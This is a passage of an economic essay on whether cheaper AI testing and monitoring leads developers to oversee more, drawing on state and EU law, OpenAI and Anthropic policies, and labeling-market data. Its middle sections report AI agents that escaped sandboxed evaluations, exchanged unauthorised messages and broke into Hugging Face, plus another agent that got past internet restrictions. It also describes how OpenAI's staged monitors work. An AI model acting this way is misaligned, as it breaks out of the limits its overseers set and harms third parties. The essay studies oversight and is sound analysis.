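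A developer that ran three tests and invited no outsiders could report that and comply, if its framework hadn't promised more. The California Legislature encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these disclosures. Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

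A developer's own promises could still make a specific amount of oversight legally binding in California. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to follow its framework. So a developer whose framework promises 300 tests per model is legally required to run at least 300. It can lower the number later by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also has good reason to leave the number out of its framework altogether, because the state can't fine it for the omission.

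The fine may be too small to make a developer delay a launch. In the earlier example, each day of delay cost a developer $5 million, so the maximum fine for one violation would equal the cost of about five hours of delay. A European fine could be much larger. At 3 percent of turnover, a company with $20 billion in turnover would owe $600 million, which equals the cost of 120 days of delay.

New York's law is similar to California's but does not apply until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks. They need the regulator's agreement to change the three-month schedule for internal risk summaries, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million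 each. But the act does not set a number of tests or a minimum time for outside evaluators.

New York's Department of Financial Services could tighten the duties later. It can write rules as needed, a broad power that California did not give its own agency, according to the law firm DWT's analysis, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might specify how much detail a framework needs. Requiring a certain number of tests would probably be harder, because the act is mainly about disclosure. DWT also warned in April that both states' laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge, because President Trump had ordered agencies to oppose state AI laws they considered too burdensome.

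Cheaper tests don't change what a developer must publish. They could have an indirect effect through reputation, since journalists and customers can now look up how much each large developer involved outsiders. But a developer that reports "two outside evaluators" reveals little about how long they had or what they could do.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has one document for regulators and another for its own policy, and comparing them gives some idea of what the law adds. OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California's law and the European Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements."

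The legal framework covers some harms that OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves out. It counts a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident as severe. The *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would no longer test models for this risk before release and would rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead. A year later, OpenAI's legal framework included harmful manipulation, one of the four dangers named in the European Code. The law probably did make OpenAI address a risk it would otherwise have left out of its frameworks. But OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory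 and thinks monitoring after release may work better than evaluations before it, so the law may not have led to any additional tests.

OpenAI's commitment to outside testing is weaker than the Code's requirement. The Code requires outside evaluations unless an exemption applies, while OpenAI writes in its published framework that it "may solicit" input from external experts, including evaluators. That framework summarizes a longer document written for European officials, which may contain a stronger commitment. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to independent evaluations only if it decides a release needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible."

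The rules for six-monthly updates have a similar gap. Under the Code, a developer can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behavioral tendencies and access to tools or other resources have not changed. OpenAI allows itself to skip one if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed." A model that gained access to new tools might therefore need an update under the Code but not under OpenAI's clause, although OpenAI promises elsewhere to update the report if new uses materially increase the risk.

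The Code could also make developers test their models by giving them extra training in dangerous subjects. OpenAI said in 2025 that no standard required this test. The Code tells developers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a relevant attacker could, and it lists extra training as one technique. If officials insist on extra training, developers will do more of this expensive testing even though it hasn't become cheaper.

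Neither of OpenAI's frameworks specifies how many tests to run or for how many days. Under the Preparedness Framework, a committee of OpenAI's leaders decides whether the automated evaluations are enough or experts should test further. So OpenAI can add automated tests as they become cheaper, or stop adding them, without changing the policy.

### If a rival releases without safeguards

The 2025 Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI reduce the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities if another developer releases a model with those capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that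 they are stronger.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up," according to Goldman and Kahn. The AI critic Gary Marcus told them that competitive pressure, rather than safety, governs OpenAI's decisions. The conditions partly address this criticism, because OpenAI could not use the clause without saying so publicly or lower its safeguards to its rival's level. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the first condition is met, and "stronger than the rival's" could be a very low standard if the rival has almost no safeguards.

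The clause affects the amount of oversight less than the criticism suggests. It covers safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but does not mention evaluations of what the model can do. It could still reduce monitoring, because OpenAI counts the monitoring of users among its safeguards. If OpenAI's policy required it to monitor all traffic in some dangerous subject, and a rival with a similar model monitored 10 percent, the clause might let OpenAI go down to 20 percent. OpenAI would have less reason to do so if monitoring were cheap, because it would save little money.

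The clause lets OpenAI require less of itself when a rival is careless, whereas Europe's Code can require more of every developer when researchers develop a better method. OpenAI would still have to follow the Code in Europe, so it could use the clause to do less only where its own policy is stricter than the law.

### Anthropic's schedule

Anthropic's policy is more specific about how often the company must assess its risks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, the third version of the policy committed the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. It also introduced a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic described as "no hard commitments." Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has sections on the timing and external review of Risk Reports and an appendix on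 commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic's schedule requires a Risk Report every three to six months, or two to four a year, however many models the company releases. California requires a transparency report for each release, so a developer that went from four releases a year to eight would have to publish twice as many. But Anthropic's schedule has the advantage that a company must keep assessing its risks even when it releases nothing.

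But the schedule doesn't determine how much work goes into a report. A team could base one report on 50 evaluations and the next on 500, and each would count as one report. If AI made each evaluation ten times cheaper, Anthropic could run ten times as many for the same money or produce the same report for less, and it would meet its schedule either way.

External review might limit corner-cutting. Anthropic says that since version 3.2, in April 2026, its policy has allowed the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, to request an external review of Risk Reports and has required the Trust to approve the reviewers. A reviewer who found a report thin could embarrass the company, but reviewing a report is not the same as retesting the model.

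### Do developers test more than they must?

Developers in the United States almost certainly test more than the law requires as a matter of routine, and if so, the legal minimum doesn't determine how much they test. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, when none of these duties applied. New York's legislators acknowledged in their Senate bill that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice. They wanted the law to make disclosures more consistent and complete. OpenAI also replayed its employees' coding tasks with Astra before the launch, which no state law required.

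Europe is harder to judge because nobody has said exactly how much testing "state of the art" requires. Developers' automated testing may well exceed it. Their outside testing may fall short, if Apollo's three days are typical and officials take the 20-business-day figure seriously. In that case, enforcement would increase demand for outside testing, so developers would buy more of it even if the price didn't fall, as the opposing view predicts.

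Testing beyond the minimum doesn't prove the Jevons view either. A developer might do it to protect its reputation or prepare for lawsuits, and still have no time for more tests when they become cheaper. An opponent of the Jevons view can therefore concede that laws don't fix the amount of testing and still argue that release dates limit it.

Written policies do not seem to automatically require more checking as it gets cheaper. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X in 2025 that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments," Goldman and Kahn report. He objected that the new Preparedness Framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. OpenAI dropped this requirement while automated tests were getting cheaper, though it may have kept running the tests anyway.

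The Code may eventually provide better evidence. Developers must tell the AI Office what access and other resources they gave their internal and outside evaluators, who are supposed to get adequate time, computing power and staff. Officials could compare successive models from the same company to see whether testing grew as it became cheaper, although they would also need the prices and a way to account for growing risk. They could also compare companies that signed the Code with Meta, which has to comply with the same law by other means.

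## Do incidents change demand more than prices do?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI began monitoring all training and testing in which its strongest models used tools. Previously, it had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It made the change within about a month of discovering that its models had broken into another company's systems. The price of monitoring probably changed little in that month, so this is a rare case in which we can separate the effect of an incident from the effect of price.

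### What OpenAI monitored before and after the breach

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in environments meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents got online, exchanged messages without permission, and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the test. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of this. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents on July 20 and disclosed it the next day.

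OpenAI already used AI monitors to check models' reasoning and actions for misbehavior. They covered many training runs for its newest models and most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not these hacking evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI later concluded that its updated monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

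On August 18, OpenAI announced that it required monitoring for all training and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated the overhead at roughly 20 percent, varying a lot between workloads. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. By November, it was monitoring all internal use of its frontier models with tools, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

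| Work with tools | Before the breach | August 18 | November 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Many frontier runs | All, at Sol's level or above | All frontier models |
| Evaluations | Not the ones in the breach | All, at Sol's level or above | All frontier models |
| Use by staff | Most coding work | Also everything done with Astra | All frontier models |

OpenAI also added reviews. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. By November, a model had to pass one safety review before OpenAI's staff could use it in their ordinary work and another before release.

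OpenAI also paused some of its work twice. The first pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause in August. The second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after an agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that this pause covered all training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models.

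A pause in training gives staff time to extend oversight, but it can also temporarily reduce checking because there is less to monitor. OpenAI also put much of its effort into isolating models from the internet and training them to behave better, neither of which is oversight. The clearest increase was in the share of its work that it monitored. We would need to know how much computing power it monitored before the breach, and at what overhead, to calculate how much its total spending on monitoring rose. If it had monitored half of the relevant work at the same 20 percent overhead, covering all of it would have doubled that spending.

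### Too fast for a price effect

The slowest fall in AI prices that Cottier gave was ninefold a year. At that rate, the price of a check would have fallen about 16 percent in the four weeks between OpenAI's disclosure of the breach and its August announcement. At an elasticity of 0.67, OpenAI would have bought about 12 percent more monitoring. At his fastest rate, 900-fold a year, it would have bought 42 percent more, but prices probably don't fall that fast for monitors that have to follow what the newest models are doing.

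Neither figure fits what happened to the hacking evaluations, which these monitors had not covered. The price of AI checks had also been falling for years, and OpenAI could have extended its monitors to those evaluations in any earlier month.

Monitoring may even have become more expensive for OpenAI that autumn. It uses computing power that the company could otherwise sell, and in September OpenAI had so little to spare that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI still went on to monitor more of its work. If the cost did rise, OpenAI's demand for monitoring almost certainly increased, because a higher price alone would have led it to buy less.

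Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power to investigate the breach. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the cost of running a model, that would pay for monitoring $20 million to $75 million worth of model use. Unless the hacking evaluations used more than that, monitoring them would have cost less than investigating afterward, even ignoring the staff's time and the damage to OpenAI's reputation. By August 7, Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, was already describing that damage as a crisis.

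Pachocki's explanation for why OpenAI hadn't bought the monitoring earlier is about risk. A change in perceived risk can greatly change how much monitoring is worth to a developer. Suppose an evaluation uses $1 million worth of computing power and might cause a $10 million accident, which monitoring would prevent. A developer that puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 100 expects monitoring to save it $100,000. After an accident, it might raise its estimate to 1 in 10, which would raise the expected saving to $1 million.

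| Monitoring overhead | Cost | Worth buying at 1 in 100? | Worth buying at 1 in 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | $200,000 | No | Yes |
| 200% | $2 million | No | No |

At an overhead of 20 percent, the accident leads the developer to start buying oversight. The price would have had to fall by more than half to have the same effect. After the accident, the developer would keep buying even if the price rose almost fivefold.

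### Why cheap monitors still mattered

Someone who holds the Jevons view can point to the last row of that table. If monitoring cost ten times as much, it would triple the developer's computing bill for each monitored evaluation, and the developer would refuse to pay even after an accident. It might check a small sample instead, or give up the evaluation.

OpenAI keeps the cost down by monitoring in stages. Inexpensive detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. For example, if the detectors add 2 percent to the computing bill and the investigators would add 200 percent by examining everything, then investigators that examine only 9 percent of the work add 18 percent. The total overhead is 20 percent. Staff review the most serious alerts and should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes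 that the alert is false. Having people read every step of every training run would probably cost more than OpenAI would pay.

Low prices do seem to have made such wide coverage possible. But OpenAI could already afford the monitors before July and was using them on other work, so their price doesn't explain why it extended them in August. The more defensible version of the Jevons view is that price determines how much oversight a company buys after an incident alarms it. If the same breach had happened in 2022, OpenAI would probably have checked far less, because it would have had to rely mostly on people.

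Once a developer monitors all of its work, a lower price can only lead to more thorough checks. If OpenAI's overhead stays near 20 percent as monitors become cheaper, OpenAI is probably checking each piece of work more closely.

### Astra, lawyers and investors

OpenAI told Fortune that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," and it had other reasons to buy more oversight that summer. One was its August 7 finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's 2025 framework already required safeguards during the development of any model at that level, so the company may partly have been meeting its own minimum.

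However, the order of events suggests that the breach came first. OpenAI stopped much of its models' tool use in research immediately after the breach. Axios reported that earlier in the week of the Astra announcement, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company was slowing testing while it improved security. The general monitoring rule also seems tied to the breach, because OpenAI set its threshold at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the breach. The research model that did most of the damage was of a similar scale. OpenAI linked only an additional rule, covering all of Astra's tool use, to the August 7 finding.

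Which of the two had more influence matters little to the dispute about price, because either would be a shift in demand. If Astra had a large influence, that would weaken only the claim that accidents in particular drive demand.

Legal risk is harder to separate from the breach, because the breach created much of it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident in the last week of August, and that other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. The subpoena came after the new monitoring rules, but OpenAI's lawyers could easily have expected one. The European Commission's power to fine developers also took effect on August 2, although OpenAI did not give this as a reason for the rules. In Tsoy's formula, the prospect of a lawsuit or fine would raise *b*, the penalty for accidents,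 and the firm would buy more safety data at any given price.

A possible stock listing could have pushed OpenAI in either direction, because investors might want evidence that a company can control its models but might also want lower costs. In July, OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team that had tested for catastrophic risks. The Next Web reports that OpenAI described this as streamlining ahead of a possible listing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* notes that Anthropic was also preparing for an expected listing. Anthropic did not pause, so the prospect of a listing can't by itself explain OpenAI's decision to do so.

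Employees were another source of pressure. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Several senior people had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the company's faster testing in 2025.

### Similar warnings, different responses

OpenAI also seems to have learned something about its models from the breach. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI first understood the breach mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to unacceptable methods because their tasks were hard. A developer that learns this about one model has reason to watch others more closely, even if it faces no lawsuits or publicity.

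Some of OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs well before the breach. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed its hacking evaluations. According to the company, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages or understand their significance.

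OpenAI responded very differently in September. Within 15 minutes, monitors detected the agent that was questioning a chatbot. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, and staff stopped the run after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models. In both May and September, agents had broken the rules by reaching the internet. Cheaper monitoring could explain why OpenAI noticed so quickly the second time, but not why it stopped so much work.

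The two cases are not perfectly comparable. By September, OpenAI had stronger models and had disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization. It was also under political pressure. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company announced the delay of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. We can't tell how much of the change came from a better understanding of the danger and how much from fear of another scandal.

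OpenAI sometimes acts on failures that only its own staff have seen. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, describes problems with a model built for long tasks. After staff saw failures that existing tests had missed, OpenAI paused their access to the model and added monitoring of whole work sessions before restoring limited access. So a public scandal isn't always necessary for a developer to add oversight, although someone with the authority to act has to learn of the failure.

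Price can also affect demand indirectly, because monitoring makes developers more likely to notice incidents. Without monitors on its training runs, OpenAI might have found the September incident weeks later or not at all. If cheap monitors reveal more incidents, and these incidents lead a developer to want more oversight, part of what looks like a shift in demand is an indirect response to the lower price. This would take longer than an ordinary response to price, and a study that simply controlled for the number of incidents would miss it.

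### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic reported in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations during evaluations. The models had internet access by mistake, so they had not escaped a closed environment. On August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

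AI monitoring was getting cheaper for both companies, and both had just had incidents, so neither fact alone explains why only one paused. They may have learned different things from their incidents. Anthropic could blame much of its problem on how people had set up the tests, while OpenAI had to explain how its models had defeated controls it trusted. But Anthropic's models had also entered real systems, which would have worried a company that expected them to stop at that point.

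Anthropic may also have been monitoring enough already. A developer with thorough oversight has less to add after an accident than one that left some of its riskiest evaluations unmonitored, even if both care equally about safety. Another possible reason is that Anthropic was less willing to lose time.

The pauses are a poor measure of demand for oversight, because a company can add monitors without pausing its training, or pause training and spend the time on network security. To compare the two companies' demand, we would need to know what share of its training and testing each monitored before and after its incidents.

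### Criticism without an accident

If reputation affects how much oversight developers buy independently of accidents, criticism alone should sometimes persuade a developer to test more. Clear cases are hard to find. Complaints that GPT-4o's tests were rushed led OpenAI to promise more time, but o3's testers made the same complaint a year later, so the criticism apparently produced no lasting change.

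Criticism seems to have had more effect after the Hugging Face breach. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI had responded by promising a technical report, which it published on August 26. OpenAI (2026) also announced in July that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, would independently assess how its models had behaved. Outsiders learned more about the incident from these steps, but the incident itself had prompted their questions.

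The causes of OpenAI's actions in September are just as difficult to separate. After warnings from former researchers had spread widely and employees had resigned, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting. That month, OpenAI also promised to let outside groups assess its models during training. Public pressure probably contributed, but Siddiqui lists OpenAI's security disclosures alongside the warnings and resignations as reasons for the company's caution.

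Accidents may have more influence than prices because outsiders can understand them. Few customers can judge whether a developer should have run 200 tests instead of 100, but anyone can see that an AI model should not break into another company's computers. A developer that tests too little but avoids accidents by luck may therefore face little pressure to test more.

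## Where do the savings go?

When the price of a check fell tenfold in the first example, a developer with an elasticity of 0.5 tripled its checks and still had $68,400 of its original $100,000 left. It could spend this money on other safety work, such as isolating its models from the internet, spend it on research into more capable models, or keep it as profit. If the checks also became faster, the developer could release its models sooner, as OpenAI seems to have done.

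| Use of the saving | What the developer's records would show |
|---|---|
| More checks | More checks per model or per million conversations, at a similar level of risk |
| Other safety work | A smaller budget for checks, but the same budget for safety as a whole |
| Capability research | A smaller safety budget, and more computing power or staff for new models than the company had planned |
| A faster release | The same checks, finished sooner, and an earlier launch |
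| Profit | Lower total spending at the same revenue |

A budget written before the price of oversight fell would be the best guide to what the company would otherwise have spent. Published spending totals are too large to show where the savings went. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) draws on the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October before listing its shares. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure quadrupled from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Saving $10 million a quarter on oversight would equal about 0.24 percent of that increase.

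Where the savings go also depends on whether the developer saves cash or computing power. Replacing contractors' labels with AI feedback saves cash, which the company can spend on anything. A more efficient monitor saves computing power, but Anthropic buys most of that under multi-year commitments, well before using it, so this year's bill wouldn't fall much. Anthropic could give the spare computing power to its researchers or sell it to customers.

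Gan suspects that researchers would have the stronger claim to the savings. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded supply. It also calls itself "first and foremost a research lab," so Gan infers that it sells less than customers would buy and values computing for research above the revenue it gives up. This is plausible, but a company can also run short because it underestimated demand, and the filing doesn't show where any particular saving went.

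### Human labelers after AI feedback

Several companies that supply human labelers grew very quickly, though they should have shrunk if developers had simply replaced people with AI feedback and kept the savings. Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates that Surge, which supplied labelers to Anthropic, reached $1.2 billion in annualized revenue in 2024 (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). About a dozen AI developers drove most of the growth, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta.

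Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, now contracts with experts who grade models' answers. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Handshake's gross annualized revenue from AI training rose from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. But The Information also reports that Scale AI missed its revenue and profit targets one year, and that customers of labeling companies have cut their spending at times.

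This growth is poor evidence of a Jevons effect, because it was AI labels that became cheaper. Human labels cost about the same as before, and some buyers moved to more expensive ones. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI* (2025) reports that Surge charges two to five times as much as Scale. If a developer moved a $10 million contract from Scale to Surge at three times the price, it would pay $30 million for the same number of labels. Surge's revenue would rise by $30 million and Scale's would fall by $10 million, but no additional outputs would be checked.

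The savings on ordinary labels also seem too small to have paid for the growth. At a dollar per human label, the 182,831 AI comparisons in *Constitutional AI* saved Anthropic less than $183,000. If all of Surge's revenue came from a dozen developers, each paid about $100 million a year. A developer would have to replace 100 million one-dollar labels a year to save that much. Most of the growth must therefore have had another cause, such as larger training budgets or a need for expertise that AI feedback couldn't supply.

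Some of the money did pay for oversight. For example, Surge's early work for OpenAI helped fine-tune models to detect harmful responses. But much of the newer work seems aimed more at raising capability. *Feeding the machine* reports that Scale asked the staffing company Mercor for 1,200 software engineers in early 2024, when AI developers were trying to teach their chatbots to code. An engineer who writes a coding problem and its solution supplies training data but doesn't check a model's behavior.

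Expert grades are harder to classify. A doctor who grades a model's medical answers is checking its behavior, which counts as oversight, but the developer may want the grades mainly because a model that gives better medical answers will sell. Often the grades serve both purposes, since a model that recommends the right dose is both more useful and less dangerous. Revenue figures can't separate the two. Contracts could help if they recorded whether people wrote problems or graded answers, and whether the grades went into training or an evaluation.

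My best guess would be useless here without those contracts, but the professions involved point towards capability as the main reason for the growth.

Human feedback is still a large operation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives a sense of the volume at one developer. Those 133 million chats are nearly a thousand times the 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness in the 2022 experiment. The ratio is rough, because a chat is not the same as a comparison and the experiment was only one project. Still, cheap AI feedback clearly didn't lead Anthropic to stop paying people.

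### What developers disclose about safety spending

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to coordinate a slowdown. It gives figures on how the company divides its computing power, and also covers how much of its research is done by AI and how well it oversees its AI agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

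Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports. Research led by AI used about 12 percent. Gan notes that the safety estimate relied on best-effort labels for a single week. That week ended on the day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents, so the figure can't include any response to the news.

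The 6 percent covers safety work in general, not just checking. It also can't show a trend, and even a falling share wouldn't necessarily mean that a company had lost interest in oversight. Suppose safety's share fell from 6 to 3 percent while total research computing quadrupled. Safety work would then use twice as much computing power as before. If each check also needed only a tenth of the computing power it used to, the company could run 20 times as many checks.

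Anthropic's registration statement is little help in updating the estimate, because the company plans and assesses its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload." Gan calculates from the filing that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's computing spending in 2025 and 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest covers research, model development, internal use and free users. If paying customers used 27 percent and everything else counted as research, a safety share of 6 percent of research would be about 4.4 percent of all computing spending.

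Anthropic probably has enough cash for oversight checks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash at $131 billion, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports how much more computing power it intends to buy. Mowshowitz thinks the filing downplays the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. But according to the filing, Anthropic has delayed releases and limited access to new models so that safety measures could keep up. Those delays and limits may have cost far more than the checks.

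Gan's model gives 50 percent of a developer's computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Gan labels this split "assumed," so the safety share is not a measurement, although it is close to Anthropic's estimate. The companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adjusts another part of its model so that competing developers choose to give 50 percent to capability research. Neither paper is evidence of what developers actually spend on safety.

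Gan cites outside estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its computing budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. The research and development figures include some safety work but don't list it separately. OpenAI puts its monitoring overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computing power it monitors, so safety's share of the total can't be worked out from that figure either.

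In July 2023, OpenAI made a much larger promise, to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. It dissolved the team responsible the following May, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Fortune reported that the team had never received close to the promised amount, which fits Leike's complaint about computing power. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety's share would have shrunk as the company's computing power grew. Once the total had quadrupled, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be only 5 percent of it.

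In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose better records, in which each company would log every job its chips run, including the chip-hours, user, model and kind of work. Their example log lists monitoring separately from research and from serving customers, so an auditor could see whether computing power freed by a cheaper monitor went to more monitoring or to training. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to measure capability research, but an error of 6 percentage points could be larger than a developer's entire safety budget.

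### When all computing gets cheaper

Cheaper computing lowers the cost of both checks and capability research. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, rival developers each divide their computing power between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a prize, such as market leadership, and safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt them all.

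Call the computing power for safety *X* and the computing power for performance *Y*. Leaving out constants, the model assumes

performance = *Y*^*v*

safety = *X*^*u* / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. The exponents *u* and *v* set how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power. θ sets how much harder it gets to make a model safe as its performance rises. For a product like a self-driving car, which few people would buy unless it were safe, θ might be low or even negative.

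If a developer multiplies both *X* and *Y* by *c*, its safety changes by a factor of *c*^(*u*−θ*v*). Increasing both therefore lowers safety if θ is greater than *u*/*v*. If *u* and *v* are both 0.5, this threshold is 1. Doubling all computing power would then raise the odds of avoiding disaster by 19 percent if θ were 0.5, and lower them by 16 percent if θ were 1.5.

Developers won't necessarily increase both uses in the same proportion, so the paper computes what they would choose in response to each other. It finds the same threshold. When computing gets cheaper for identical rivals, the chance of a safe outcome falls if and only if θ exceeds *u*/*v*. The rivals must be identical for this to hold, because if only one developer gets a large enough discount, its rivals can barely compete and it can make its model very safe.

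This result is about an input to both safety and performance, so it doesn't mean that cheaper oversight makes models less safe. If only checking becomes cheaper, the developer gets more safety from each unit of *X* but no more than before from each unit of *Y*, and the same equations give a different answer.

Suppose two identical developers compete for a $10 billion prize, and a disaster would cost each of them the prize plus another $5 billion. Both exponents are 0.5, θ is 1.5, and each developer starts with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. The table counts all safety work as checking.

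| | Each developer's safety spending | Each developer's performance spending | Chance that each causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the old prices | $405 million | $405 million | 10% |
| All computing ten times cheaper | $465 million | $271 million | 12% |
| Only checks ten times cheaper | $269 million | $699 million | 6.1% |

When all computing gets cheaper, both developers spend more on safety but still become more dangerous. They spend less on performance, but that money buys 6.7 times as much computing power, and the more capable models are harder to make safe.

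When only checks get cheaper, each developer runs 6.6 times as many and spends $136 million less on them. This meets the quantity condition but not the spending condition. Performance spending rises by $294 million, more than twice the saving, because better checks make a more capable model less risky to build and the winner more likely to survive to collect the prize. If the developers had kept performance spending at $405 million, each developer's chance of causing a disaster would have fallen to about 4.6 percent instead of 6.1 percent.

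These figures depend heavily on θ, which nobody has measured well. If θ is near zero, cheaper checks would encourage much less spending on performance. The example still shows why a developer's safety budget is a poor measure of its safety, since the budget rises in the case where the danger grows and falls in the case where it shrinks.

There is also a more practical reason to expect savings to go to capability research. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when AI makes researchers more productive, a developer has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, because they have more ideas worth testing. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If AI made labor four times as productive, an extra unit of computing power would produce about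 2.1 times as much progress as before.

The models that reduce the computing power needed for checks may therefore also make computing power more valuable for other uses. If a check needs a tenth of the computing power it used to, but each unit could now produce 2.1 times as much research progress, the research a developer gives up to run the check falls by a factor of only about 4.7, rather than ten.

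## What happened in other fields when checking became cheaper

Some kinds of checking have become much cheaper for auditors, hospitals and software companies, and researchers have measured some of what followed. None of these cases closely matches AI oversight, but they are useful because AI developers disclose too little for anyone to measure directly how they respond to price.

### Financial audit

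An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. American law requires listed companies to have an audit every year, so cheaper auditing can hardly change the number of audits, but it can change how much the auditor examines, how many people do the work and what the client pays.

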